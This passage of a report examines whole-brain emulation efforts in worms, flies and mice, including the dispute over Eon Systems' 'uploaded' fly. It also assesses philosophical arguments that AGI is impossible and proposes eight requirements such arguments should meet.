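*Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long, looks like the easiest animal to copy completely. It has 302 neurons, and biologists published its wiring diagram, or connectome, in 1986. Forty years later, nobody has fully emulated it. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, ordinary consumer hardware is powerful enough for this, so a lack of computing power isn't the reason.

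The connectome shows which neurons touch and where their synapses are, but not how strongly each synapse acts or how each cell responds to its input. Measuring those properties requires electrical recordings, which experimenters have made for only a small share of the worm's ion channels. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, fills many of the gaps with values from other species. Most of the worm's neurons also seem to signal through gradual changes in voltage instead of spikes, so programmers can't simply use a standard spiking-neuron model.

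Many of the worm's signals don't travel through synapses. Its genes encode more than 300 neuropeptides, and biologists have identified 461 pairings between these chemicals and the receptors that detect them. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons one at a time, recorded the others, and measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took different routes from those the connectome suggests, because neurons also release chemicals outside their synapses. Premise 2 covers these signals because it includes the chemicals between cells, but a copy based on the wiring alone would get these signals wrong. Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation of the worm that includes neuropeptides.

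Recordings of neural activity could help modellers infer the missing numbers, but the worm bends and stretches as it crawls, which makes its neurons hard to track. One of the largest datasets covers about 150 neurons in the head, half of the worm's total, in 16-minute sessions at fewer than two images per second.

The most complete model so far is probably BAAIWorm, which Mengdi Zhao and colleagues published in 2024. It connects 136 neurons, each with many compartments, to a simulated body with 96 muscles in simulated fluid. The virtual worm moves towards food in a realistic zigzag. But the researchers could check only five of the neurons individually against electrical recordings, and they adjusted the connections until the whole network's activity resembled recordings from real worms. The resemblance is weak evidence that they found the right connections, because other settings might have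 fitted equally well.

Other researchers train artificial networks to predict the worm's neural activity from earlier activity, without modeling its biology. Quilee Simeon and colleagues used recordings from 284 worms and could predict up to about 20 seconds ahead. For one type of network, doubling the data cut the error by about 36%. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate from this trend that accurate predictions over about two minutes would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. Such a network would still be a simulation rather than an emulation, because its internal steps needn't resemble the worm's.

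One finding from worm research favours the replication argument. Up to 40 to 50 percent of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex, yet both crawl, feed and learn normally. Evidently, a copy doesn't need every synapse in the right place to be a working worm, as long as it doesn't have to match a particular individual. Biologists don't yet know which differences are harmless.

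The history of attempts to emulate the worm is good evidence that a connectome isn't enough, and that missing measurements can delay an emulation for decades. It is little evidence that neurons are uncomputable, because nobody has tested whether a model with all the relevant measurements works.

### A fruit fly's brain in simple neurons

The fruit fly has several hundred times as many neurons as the worm, but modellers have arguably made more progress with it. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, which describes a model of more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synaptic connections in the adult fly's brain. Each model neuron is a leaky integrate-and-fire cell, a simple kind of point neuron. An incoming spike raises or lowers its voltage by an amount that depends on the number of synapses between the two cells.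 Whether the voltage rises or falls depends on which chemical the sending cell releases, which the researchers inferred from microscope images. All the model neurons have the same electrical constants, so they differ only in their wiring and in whether their connections are excitatory or inhibitory.

Shiu and colleagues made chosen sensory neurons in the model fire and observed which other cells became active. When they activated the neurons that detect sugar or water, the model correctly identified cells that respond to tastes and that a fly needs to start feeding. It also predicted which neurons in the brain's feeding region would make motor neurons fire. They tested those predictions in living flies by switching the neurons on with light and watching the flies' behaviour. The model also predicted how sweet, bitter and other tastes interact, and which neurons take part when a fly cleans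 its antennae.

These successes are impressive for such a simple model, and the tests in living flies make them stronger evidence than a match to data used to fit the model. They give premise 3 limited support by showing that some circuits work much the same when a crude rule replaces each neuron. They also support premise 4, since one computer ran the whole brain model. But feeding and grooming are fairly fixed responses controlled by strong pathways. The model leaves out dendrite shapes, most of the variety in ion channels, and nearly all learning. It also has no hunger or arousal, so unlike a real fly, it responds to sugar the same way whether or not it has just eaten.

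### The "uploaded" fly

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and eats. A display of its simulated brain flickers beside it. The company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote, "We've uploaded a fruit fly."

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the company combined Shiu's brain model with a published model of the fly's visual system and a simulated body called NeuroMechFly, which has 87 joints. The program repeats four steps:

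1. An event in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, activates the corresponding sensory neurons.
2. The brain model calculates the next 15 milliseconds of activity.
3. The program reads a few descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain towards the body, and turns their activity into commands such as "go forward" or "turn left".
4. The body carries out the commands for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses.

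In a real fly, more than a thousand descending neurons run from the brain to the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, where thousands more neurons coordinate the legs. The virtual fly has no nerve cord. It moves its legs with software that other researchers had trained to imitate real walking. Eon Systems also says it chose the links between brain and body by hand, somewhat arbitrarily, and calls the simulated vision "decorative" because it has little influence on what the fly does.

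The essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that the body model produces most of the behavior that viewers credit to the brain. A short script that told the fly to groom if dusty, feed if it tasted sugar and otherwise walk forward would produce nearly the same video. The essay reserves "upload" for a copy that can do everything the original fly could, including respond to new situations as it would have. Andregg replied that uploading comes in degrees. But Eon Systems' *Announcement* (2026) says that a successful high-fidelity upload of a person "should feel like you", a far higher standard than this fly meets. Kenneth Hayworth, who advised the company, says in Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* that he had urged it not to claim an upload without very good evidence.

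Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and her colleagues answered the video with *The digital sphinx*, in which they connected a simulated worm's nervous system to a simulated fly's body. They left the worm network unchanged and trained artificial networks to translate between it and the body, rewarding these networks when the legs moved like a real fly's. The fly learned to walk even though no animal has ever had that combination of brain and body, so realistic walking is poor evidence that a brain model is right.

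However, the sphinx doesn't prove that the worm network was useless. One reviewer pointed out that the worm's neurons generate rhythms for crawling, which the training might have adapted for walking. Reviewers recommended repeating the experiment with a randomly connected network or a scrambled connectome, neither of which the researchers had tried. It is also unclear how closely the sphinx resembles Eon's fly, because accounts of the fly conflict. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that Eon joined the fly's parts with the same kind of training, but the company's account describes links chosen by hand and ready-made walking software.

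Shiu, who is now Eon's head of engineering, told The Transmitter that the virtual fly is "not a full blown copy" and suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model. The virtual fly adds little evidence for the replication argument beyond what his earlier brain model provided. It does show that a simulated brain can exchange signals with a simulated body in a continuous loop, which any emulation will have to do.

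A better version may soon be possible, because in June 2026 *Nature* published a connectome that follows the fly's circuits beyond the brain. According to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new embodied connectome reveals*, the connectome challenges the idea that the brain controls behaviour centrally. If that challenge is right, a model without a nerve cord leaves out much of what produces the fly's behaviour.

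### The cortex of a mouse

Shiu's model represents each neuron as a single point. In November 2025 the University of Electro-Communications (2025) in Tokyo announced a much more detailed simulation, which Rin Kuriyama, Kaaya Akira and colleagues built with the Allen Institute in Seattle. It represents the whole cortex of a mouse, with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, and ran on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. Each neuron is divided into a tree of compartments, and the program calculates the flow of ions and the voltage in each compartment, as in the single-cell models derived from Hodgkin and Huxley's work.

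Liarokapis (2025) writes in *Simulation of How Brain Works* that the program took about 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity. *Fugaku supercomputer powers detailed mouse brain simulation* gives the same figure as a maximum. At that speed, simulating a day of activity in the cortex would take about a month.

The simulation strongly supports premise 4. An existing machine can run millions of detailed neuron models together at a slow but usable speed. A human brain has almost 10,000 times as many neurons, so simulating one in the same way is a matter of having enough computing power.

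The simulation provides much less support for premise 3. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute told GeekWire that a supercomputer can run a brain model that still has gaps and errors. He said the result demonstrates technical feasibility, and that a realistic simulation would take much more experimental data and modelling. The model's 26 billion connections can't be copied from a real mouse, because the largest piece of mouse cortex mapped in full detail is one cubic millimetre. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* shows the simulated cortex at rest, so the run doesn't test whether the model could recognise an object or learn a route through a maze. The simulation also covers only the cortex. A mouse's whole brain has about 70 million neurons, so the model is far from a whole brain by Zanichelli and colleagues' definition.

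### What researchers still can't measure

Zanichelli and colleagues rated existing brain models on ten features and found none that scored well on all of them. Some features were missing from every model. They consider the shortage of data a more fundamental obstacle than computing power. They estimate that a simple model of a whole mouse brain would need about 10¹⁴ operations per second, which a single modern chip can perform. The same model would need 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, several times what one such chip has, so the main hardware problem is storing data and moving it between chips.

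Nobody has recorded the individual spikes of more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. The closest attempts have been in larval zebrafish, which are transparent and have about 100,000 neurons. Researchers can record from roughly 80 percent of the larval brain, but only by measuring calcium, which rises when a cell is active. These recordings typically take 1 to 30 images per second, which is too slow to detect individual spikes in many neurons. In mice, the same method reaches about a million neurons, or around 1 percent of the brain. Electrodes can detect single spikes, but only in a few thousand cells at a time.

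Methods for mapping a brain's wiring have improved much faster than methods for recording its activity. Reconstructing one neuron cost about $16,500 in the original worm project and roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish. Anatomists work on preserved tissue and can take as long as they need, whereas researchers recording activity have to capture it in real time without damaging the living brain. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect detailed maps of mammalian brains long before anyone can record from most of the cells in them.

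They suggest using small animals to close the gap. Researchers would measure the wiring, molecules and activity of the same individual worm, fish or fly, and learn from these how a neuron's structure determines its behaviour. They could then apply what they learned to mammals, for which they would have only the structure. The plan is sensible, but it assumes that the relationship between structure and behaviour carries over between species. The worm is a doubtful guide to mammals, since most of its neurons don't appear to spike.

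The same experiments could show which biological details an emulation needs. In a model of a small animal, researchers could add or remove a feature, such as gap junctions or glial cells, and see whether the predictions got better or worse.

The field also has no agreed test of success. After the dispute over Eon's fly, Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, called for shared definitions and criteria. Zanichelli and colleagues want tests to cover behaviour in a body and responses to controlled interference, as well as predictions of ordinary activity. For example, an experimenter could silence the same combination of neurons in a living fly and in its model, using a combination that the modellers had not used for fitting, and compare how the two behave. A script with only the rule "if dusty, groom" would fail that test because it has no neurons to silence.

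## What an argument against AGI has to specify

Eon Systems could call its virtual fly an upload partly because nobody had agreed what an upload must be able to do. Arguments against AGI often have a similar weakness. Critics point out that neurons differ from computer chips, but they don't always say which difference would stop a computer from doing something people can do.

### A dispute about neurons and bits

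In *My Current Thoughts on the AI Strategic Landscape*, Heninger writes that whole brain emulation seems impossible on a classical computer and that AGI is "extraordinarily difficult or impossible". His reasons include the possibility of chaos at every scale in the brain and the failure to emulate the worm *C. elegans*. He is sympathetic to quantum theories of the mind but doesn't think any existing one has solid evidence. He also doubts that a deterministic program with a simple random number generator could model a person well.

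His definition of AGI, "Anything You Can Do I Can Do Better", is demanding. It includes things that aren't well-specified tasks, such as choosing one's own goals, inventing new skills and responding well to completely new situations. A machine could fall short of this definition and still have human-level general intelligence, since no person does everything better than everyone else.

In the comments, one reader objected that brains can invent quantum mechanics because they run algorithms suited to that kind of work, and that no algorithm succeeds because of chaos. The reader argued that our ancestors never had to learn how rocket engines work, so the brain's learning method must rely on very general assumptions, such as that patterns recur and that things are made of other things. The reader doubted that such a general method could be impossibly complicated, although the knowledge it produces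 might be. Someone else replied that evolution often produces convoluted mechanisms, and that nobody has established that brains run algorithms at all.

Heninger answered with an analogy to Shor's algorithm, which factors large numbers quickly on a quantum computer by using operations that ordinary computers lack. He suggested that neurons might also differ from bits in some important way, though he wasn't very confident in the comparison. The first reader pointed out that an ordinary computer can do the same calculation, but exponentially more slowly with known methods. The analogy therefore suggests that a digital brain might be intractable rather than uncomputable. Mathematicians also knew how to factor numbers slowly before anyone had a quantum computer, whereas nobody has a program for superintelligence that merely runs too slowly. Heninger thinks researchers lack both the knowledge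 of how to build such a system and chips that could run models of neurons at a reasonable speed.

The reader also described a better version of Heninger's argument. Perhaps human-like intelligence requires repeatedly solving a certain subproblem, and the proteins in a neuron's membrane solve it extremely fast. A computer might then need an enormous number of chips to match their speed. The reader thought this coherent but very implausible, and asked what the subproblem was and how neurons solved it.

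Heninger didn't name one. He replied that every known case of human intelligence involves a brain, that brains consist of neurons, that neurons behave very differently from bits, and that these differences may matter for some of the things brains do. He added that nobody has yet seen similar intelligence run on both a brain and a computer, even for very simple brains. Another participant found this reasonable but thought the original post implied a stronger claim, that the differences very probably matter. To support that claim, Heninger would need to describe something that happens in the brain when a person learns rocket engineering and that a digital computer would struggle to reproduce.

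Heninger is right that ignorance about neurons is a reason for doubt. If nobody knows which details matter, nobody can be sure that a given model includes them. But this doubt can't establish that AGI is impossible, or even unlikely. For neurons to block AGI, they must do something that a computer can't do with a practical amount of computation, some intellectual ability must depend on it, and no other method can provide that ability. Suppose someone gives the first of these claims an even chance, and each of the others an even chance if the earlier ones are true. The probability that all three are true is then only one in eight. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a conclusion that depends on several claims can be unlikely even when each claim is plausible.

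### Eight requirements

The following list is this report's own synthesis, based on that exchange and on the objections in earlier sections. Someone who argues that AGI is impossible should:

1. **Name the process.** It isn't enough to say that neurons are complicated. One participant in the exchange did better by pointing out that brains have much more memory than AI hardware and faster access to it. This is a specific difference, although engineers can reduce it.
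2. **Say what kind of obstacle it is.** The process might be uncomputable, intractable or unknown, or the objection might be that a computer's version isn't the real thing. Someone who calls a process intractable has to show that every method of computing it costs too much. Someone who says that nobody knows the right model has to explain why nobody ever will.
3. **Show that brains use it.** A process can occur in neurons without contributing to thought.
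4. **Tie it to an ability that can be tested.** Otherwise nobody can check whether a machine lacks the ability.
5. **Show that its effect exceeds the brain's own noise.**
6. **Rule out other routes to the ability.** A computer may be able to do the task by a method that no brain uses.
7. **Avoid proving too much.** The same reasoning shouldn't imply that human intelligence is impossible, or that computers can't do things they already do.
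8. **Say what observation would count against the argument.**

The requirement about noise doesn't exclude every small effect. Suppose a process shifts a neuron's voltage by 0.01 mV, while noise typically shifts it by 0.2 mV. Averaging 400 independent readings would reduce the noise to the size of the effect, and 400 neurons could provide those readings at once. A critic could therefore base an argument on a very weak process by showing that the brain averages its effects in this way.

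Critics often show that brains use a process without ruling out other routes to the same ability. Landgrebe and Smith point out that psychoactive substances impair thinking, and take this as evidence that intelligence requires the whole system to work. The impairment is good evidence that human brains depend on the chemistry those substances disturb, but it doesn't show that every intelligent system must depend on it. Similarly, water in the fuel stops a petrol engine, but this doesn't show that every car needs fuel, since electric cars run without it.

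An argument could meet all eight requirements. Suppose people could reliably solve a puzzle in about the same time however many pieces it had, while the time every known program needed doubled with each extra piece. Suppose also that blocking one process in people's neurons removed this ability and nothing else, and that mathematicians proved no program could solve the puzzle much faster than the known ones. This would be strong evidence that digital computers can't match people at that task. The argument would fail if larger puzzles slowed people down as much as they slowed the programs.

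Some arguments don't need every item on the list. A proof that no method can learn human behaviour wouldn't have to name a process in neurons. Someone who claims only that AGI is unlikely this century also has to specify much less than someone who claims it is impossible.

### Sorting objections by level and force

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) sorts 14 objections to digital consciousness by three levels of description, adapted from the neuroscientist David Marr. An objection can concern which outputs a system produces for given inputs, which algorithm it uses to produce them, or what it is physically made of and how its parts interact.

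Campero and colleagues also grade each objection by its force. At degree 1, consciousness depends on something besides computation, but a digital system might still have it. At degree 2, digital consciousness faces serious practical obstacles. At degree 3, it is strictly impossible. For example, they place the Gödel argument at the level of inputs and outputs with degree 3, and the complexity of living cells at the physical level with degree 2.

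One observation can lead to several different objections. For example, critics of the "neuron doctrine" say that spikes aren't the only brain activity that matters. They might mean that a mind needs real neurochemistry, that the brain's algorithms are analog, or that its computations are too complex for a digital computer. They might also mean only that programmers should choose a different algorithm, which isn't an objection to digital minds.

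Researchers such as Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun argue that particular AI methods lack something essential for general intelligence. Campero and colleagues point out that this is an objection to digital minds in general only if every digital method will have similar limitations. If some other program would overcome them, engineers can use the criticism to work out what to build.

The scheme works differently for intelligence. Whether a machine is an AGI depends on what it can do, that is, on its inputs and outputs. A difference in algorithm or material therefore counts against AGI only if it causes a difference in performance that no other program could remove. For consciousness, the material might matter even if performance stayed the same.

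Integrated information theory illustrates this contrast clearly. According to the theory, a system's consciousness depends on how its physical parts affect one another. Campero and colleagues reproduce an example with three networks of three binary units each. All three give an output after receiving eight 1s, but under the theory they have different causal structures, and one splits into two separate entities. The theory also implies that an unconscious system could produce any behaviour that a conscious system can. Someone who accepts it could deny that a digital computer is conscious and still expect it to match people at every task.

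Physical time is another example. If someone paused a simulated brain for 1,000 years in the middle of an experience, it would be hard to say what the simulated person felt. But if the person was solving an equation, the pause would only delay the answer by 1,000 years.

### The main arguments compared

The table applies the most important requirements to six arguments. The last column gives the largest gap in each.

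| Argument | Process named | Kind of obstacle | Do brains rely on it? | Ability at stake | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cicurel and Nicolelis | Electromagnetic fields in the brain | Uncomputable | Fields can slightly shift spike times | Handling meaning | No reason to think the fields are uncomputable |
| Chaos | Rapid growth of tiny disturbances | Intractable or impossible | Chaos occurs in some circuits, but its use is uncertain | Possibly creativity and fast responses | No ability known to depend on details finer than the noise |
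| Penrose | Collapse of superpositions in microtubules | Uncomputable | Very little evidence | Recognising mathematical truths | No law of collapse, and no proof that people have the ability |
| Cell chemistry | Reactions inside and around neurons | Intractable | Yes, for example in forming lasting memories | Memory and general performance | No minimum amount of computation for human-level performance |
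| Landgrebe and Smith | Non-ergodic behaviour of complex systems | No obtainable model | People do cope with new situations | Coping with new situations | No step that a program couldn't carry out |
| Ingenia theorem | Learning human behaviour from examples | Intractable | Not relevant | Human-like behaviour | Also rules out learning that already works |

Penrose's argument is the most specific. He names an ability and a structure in neurons, gives a formula for when superpositions collapse, and claims that the result is uncomputable. Experimenters can test parts of this, which is a strength. But the evidence so far is weak, and Hameroff and Penrose have revised the theory's collapse time, so evidence against one version may not count against another.

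An experiment more relevant than those on microtubules would give mathematicians and programs unfamiliar formal systems, some with hidden contradictions, and ask which are consistent. If the mathematicians kept beating every program as the systems became more complicated, Penrose's view would gain support. No finite test could prove that people have an uncomputable ability, but this one could count against his view if the mathematicians made as many mistakes as the programs. Church's 1932 system was inconsistent, which suggests that people are far from infallible at this task.

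Landgrebe and Smith also propose a test. They predict that machines will fail evaluations that are continually renewed. However, they are confident that nobody can design an evaluation that detects reliability in a changing world and doesn't become a target for optimisation. They could therefore blame the evaluation if a machine passed, while a failure would support their thesis. They could fix this by naming in advance a test that they would accept as evidence against their thesis if a machine passed it.

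Landgrebe and Smith's argument also covers too much. They write that complex systems include all organisms and all of inanimate nature, and that mathematical models can't capture the behaviour of such systems. Taken literally, this would rule out the Hodgkin–Huxley model of the squid's axon. If they mean only that no model captures everything, they have to explain why intelligence requires what the models leave out.

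Simon (2023) describes some features attributed to complex systems. In phosphorylation reactions, for instance, proteins, enzymes and the energy-carrying molecule ATP play different roles, whereas mass and velocity are enough to describe the objects in a Newtonian system. Complex systems also typically involve all four basic physical forces. These features can make modelling harder, but a laptop also involves all four forces, and programmers can predict its output without modelling the nuclei of its atoms.

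Guerzhoy's point about ImageNet makes the Ingenia theorem the clearest case of proving too much. Either the mathematics doesn't capture what people mean by "intractable", or the proof is flawed, or engineers somehow did something intractable. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that the real task is at least as hard as Dr. Ingenia's, because Dr. Ingenia works under ideal conditions. But Dr. Ingenia's method must work on arbitrary data, which makes the task harder, so learning from people may be easier than the theorem implies. Guerzhoy adds that whether learning works depends partly on what the world is like, so an argument that it can't work needs evidence about the world.

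van Rooij and her colleagues still keep computation as a tool for building theories of the mind. They reject what they call "makeism", the view that building a mind is enough to explain it. Their argument is about what engineers can build, so evidence that neurons are computable wouldn't answer it.

### "The brain is not a computer"

The claim that the brain is not a computer is harder to test because people mean different things by it. In *Why the brain is not a computer*, Cooperrider (2026) introduces an interview with the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, who has written about how neuroscientists simplify the brain. Cooperrider calls the comparison with a computer very fruitful but asks whether it also misleads people. That is a reasonable concern about how scientists think, but it doesn't follow that a computer can't do what a brain does.

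Chirimuuta and Cooperrider also discuss whether consciousness is more like chess or soccer. People can play chess with wooden pieces, on a screen or by post, but they can't play soccer without something to kick. Most intellectual tasks, such as finding a proof, resemble chess in this respect. Someone who thinks intelligence is more like soccer should name an intellectual task that needs a living brain.

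In *From Maps to Metabolism*, Bishop and Nasuto (2026) defend the more precise position that computation is a description an observer applies to a physical system, and that consciousness depends on physical processes grounded in metabolism. To illustrate the first claim, suppose an electronic gate outputs 5 volts only when both its inputs are at 5 volts. The gate calculates "and" if 5 volts stands for 1 and 0 volts for 0, but it calculates "or" if someone swaps the labels.

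This may be a problem for the view that computation produces consciousness, but it isn't one for AGI, because changing the labels doesn't change the voltages. If the gate helps to control a robot, the robot moves the same way under either description. Bishop and Nasuto accept Searle's point that a system could behave exactly like a genuine agent without understanding anything. Their objection is therefore that a computer wouldn't have a real mind, and it doesn't identify a task at which the computer would fail.

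They also suggest that consciousness could have causal power of its own. If it gave people abilities that no program could match, their objection would apply to AGI too. They would then need to say which abilities depend on consciousness and how an experiment could detect its effect.

### What supporters of AGI have to specify

People who say that AGI is achievable also make claims that need support. They sometimes argue that brains obey physical laws, that computers can simulate physical systems, and that AGI is therefore achievable. Without further conditions, the same reasoning would show that meteorologists can predict the weather on a particular day next year. They can avoid this problem by requiring only that a simulation produce the right type of behaviour, but they still have to show that their model would do so.

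A claim that computers can emulate brains means little unless it specifies how much detail the emulation needs. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that modeling single molecules would take ten trillion trillion times as much computing power as modeling spiking neurons.

This also applies to gradual replacement. According to Campero and colleagues, the philosopher Rosa Cao argues that a neuron's function can't be separated from its material as easily as the usual story assumes. A replacement would have to respond to many chemicals in ways that depended on its location and history, and keep changing its own connections. A simulation of the whole brain avoids part of this difficulty because its neurons don't have to exchange real chemicals with living cells, but it still has to calculate every chemical effect that matters.

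Supporters should also say where the model would come from. If they expect to scan a brain, they should explain how the scan would reveal what a wiring diagram leaves out, such as the strength of each synapse, or why those details don't matter. If they expect a network to learn general intelligence, they should give a reason to think that training will produce it, not just that a large network could represent it.

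People who argue against AGI should also say how they would test the resulting machine. For an emulation, researchers could choose the tests before building the model, include tests of how it responds to interference, and keep some recordings out of the fitting. For a machine that doesn't copy a brain, examiners need new problems across the whole range of intellectual tasks and a standard for success set beforehand.

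Some people think existing systems already meet such a standard. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports an argument that we credit people with general intelligence on "much weaker evidence" than language models have already provided. This is a fair challenge to anyone who keeps raising the standard for machines. But we need less evidence about a new colleague because we already know a lot about people. Someone who can explain a contract can usually also remember a conversation and notice when a plan has failed. A machine may have a different mix of strengths and weaknesses, so examiners have to test more of its abilities separately.

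Supporters should also say what would change their minds. One failed project wouldn't show much, since its builders might have left something out. But suppose researchers measured everything they considered relevant in a worm, and their model still couldn't learn as the worm does. If adding more biological detail repeatedly failed to help, that would be evidence against the claim that such models are enough. It would be evidence against AGI more generally only if other methods also kept failing at some ability that people have.
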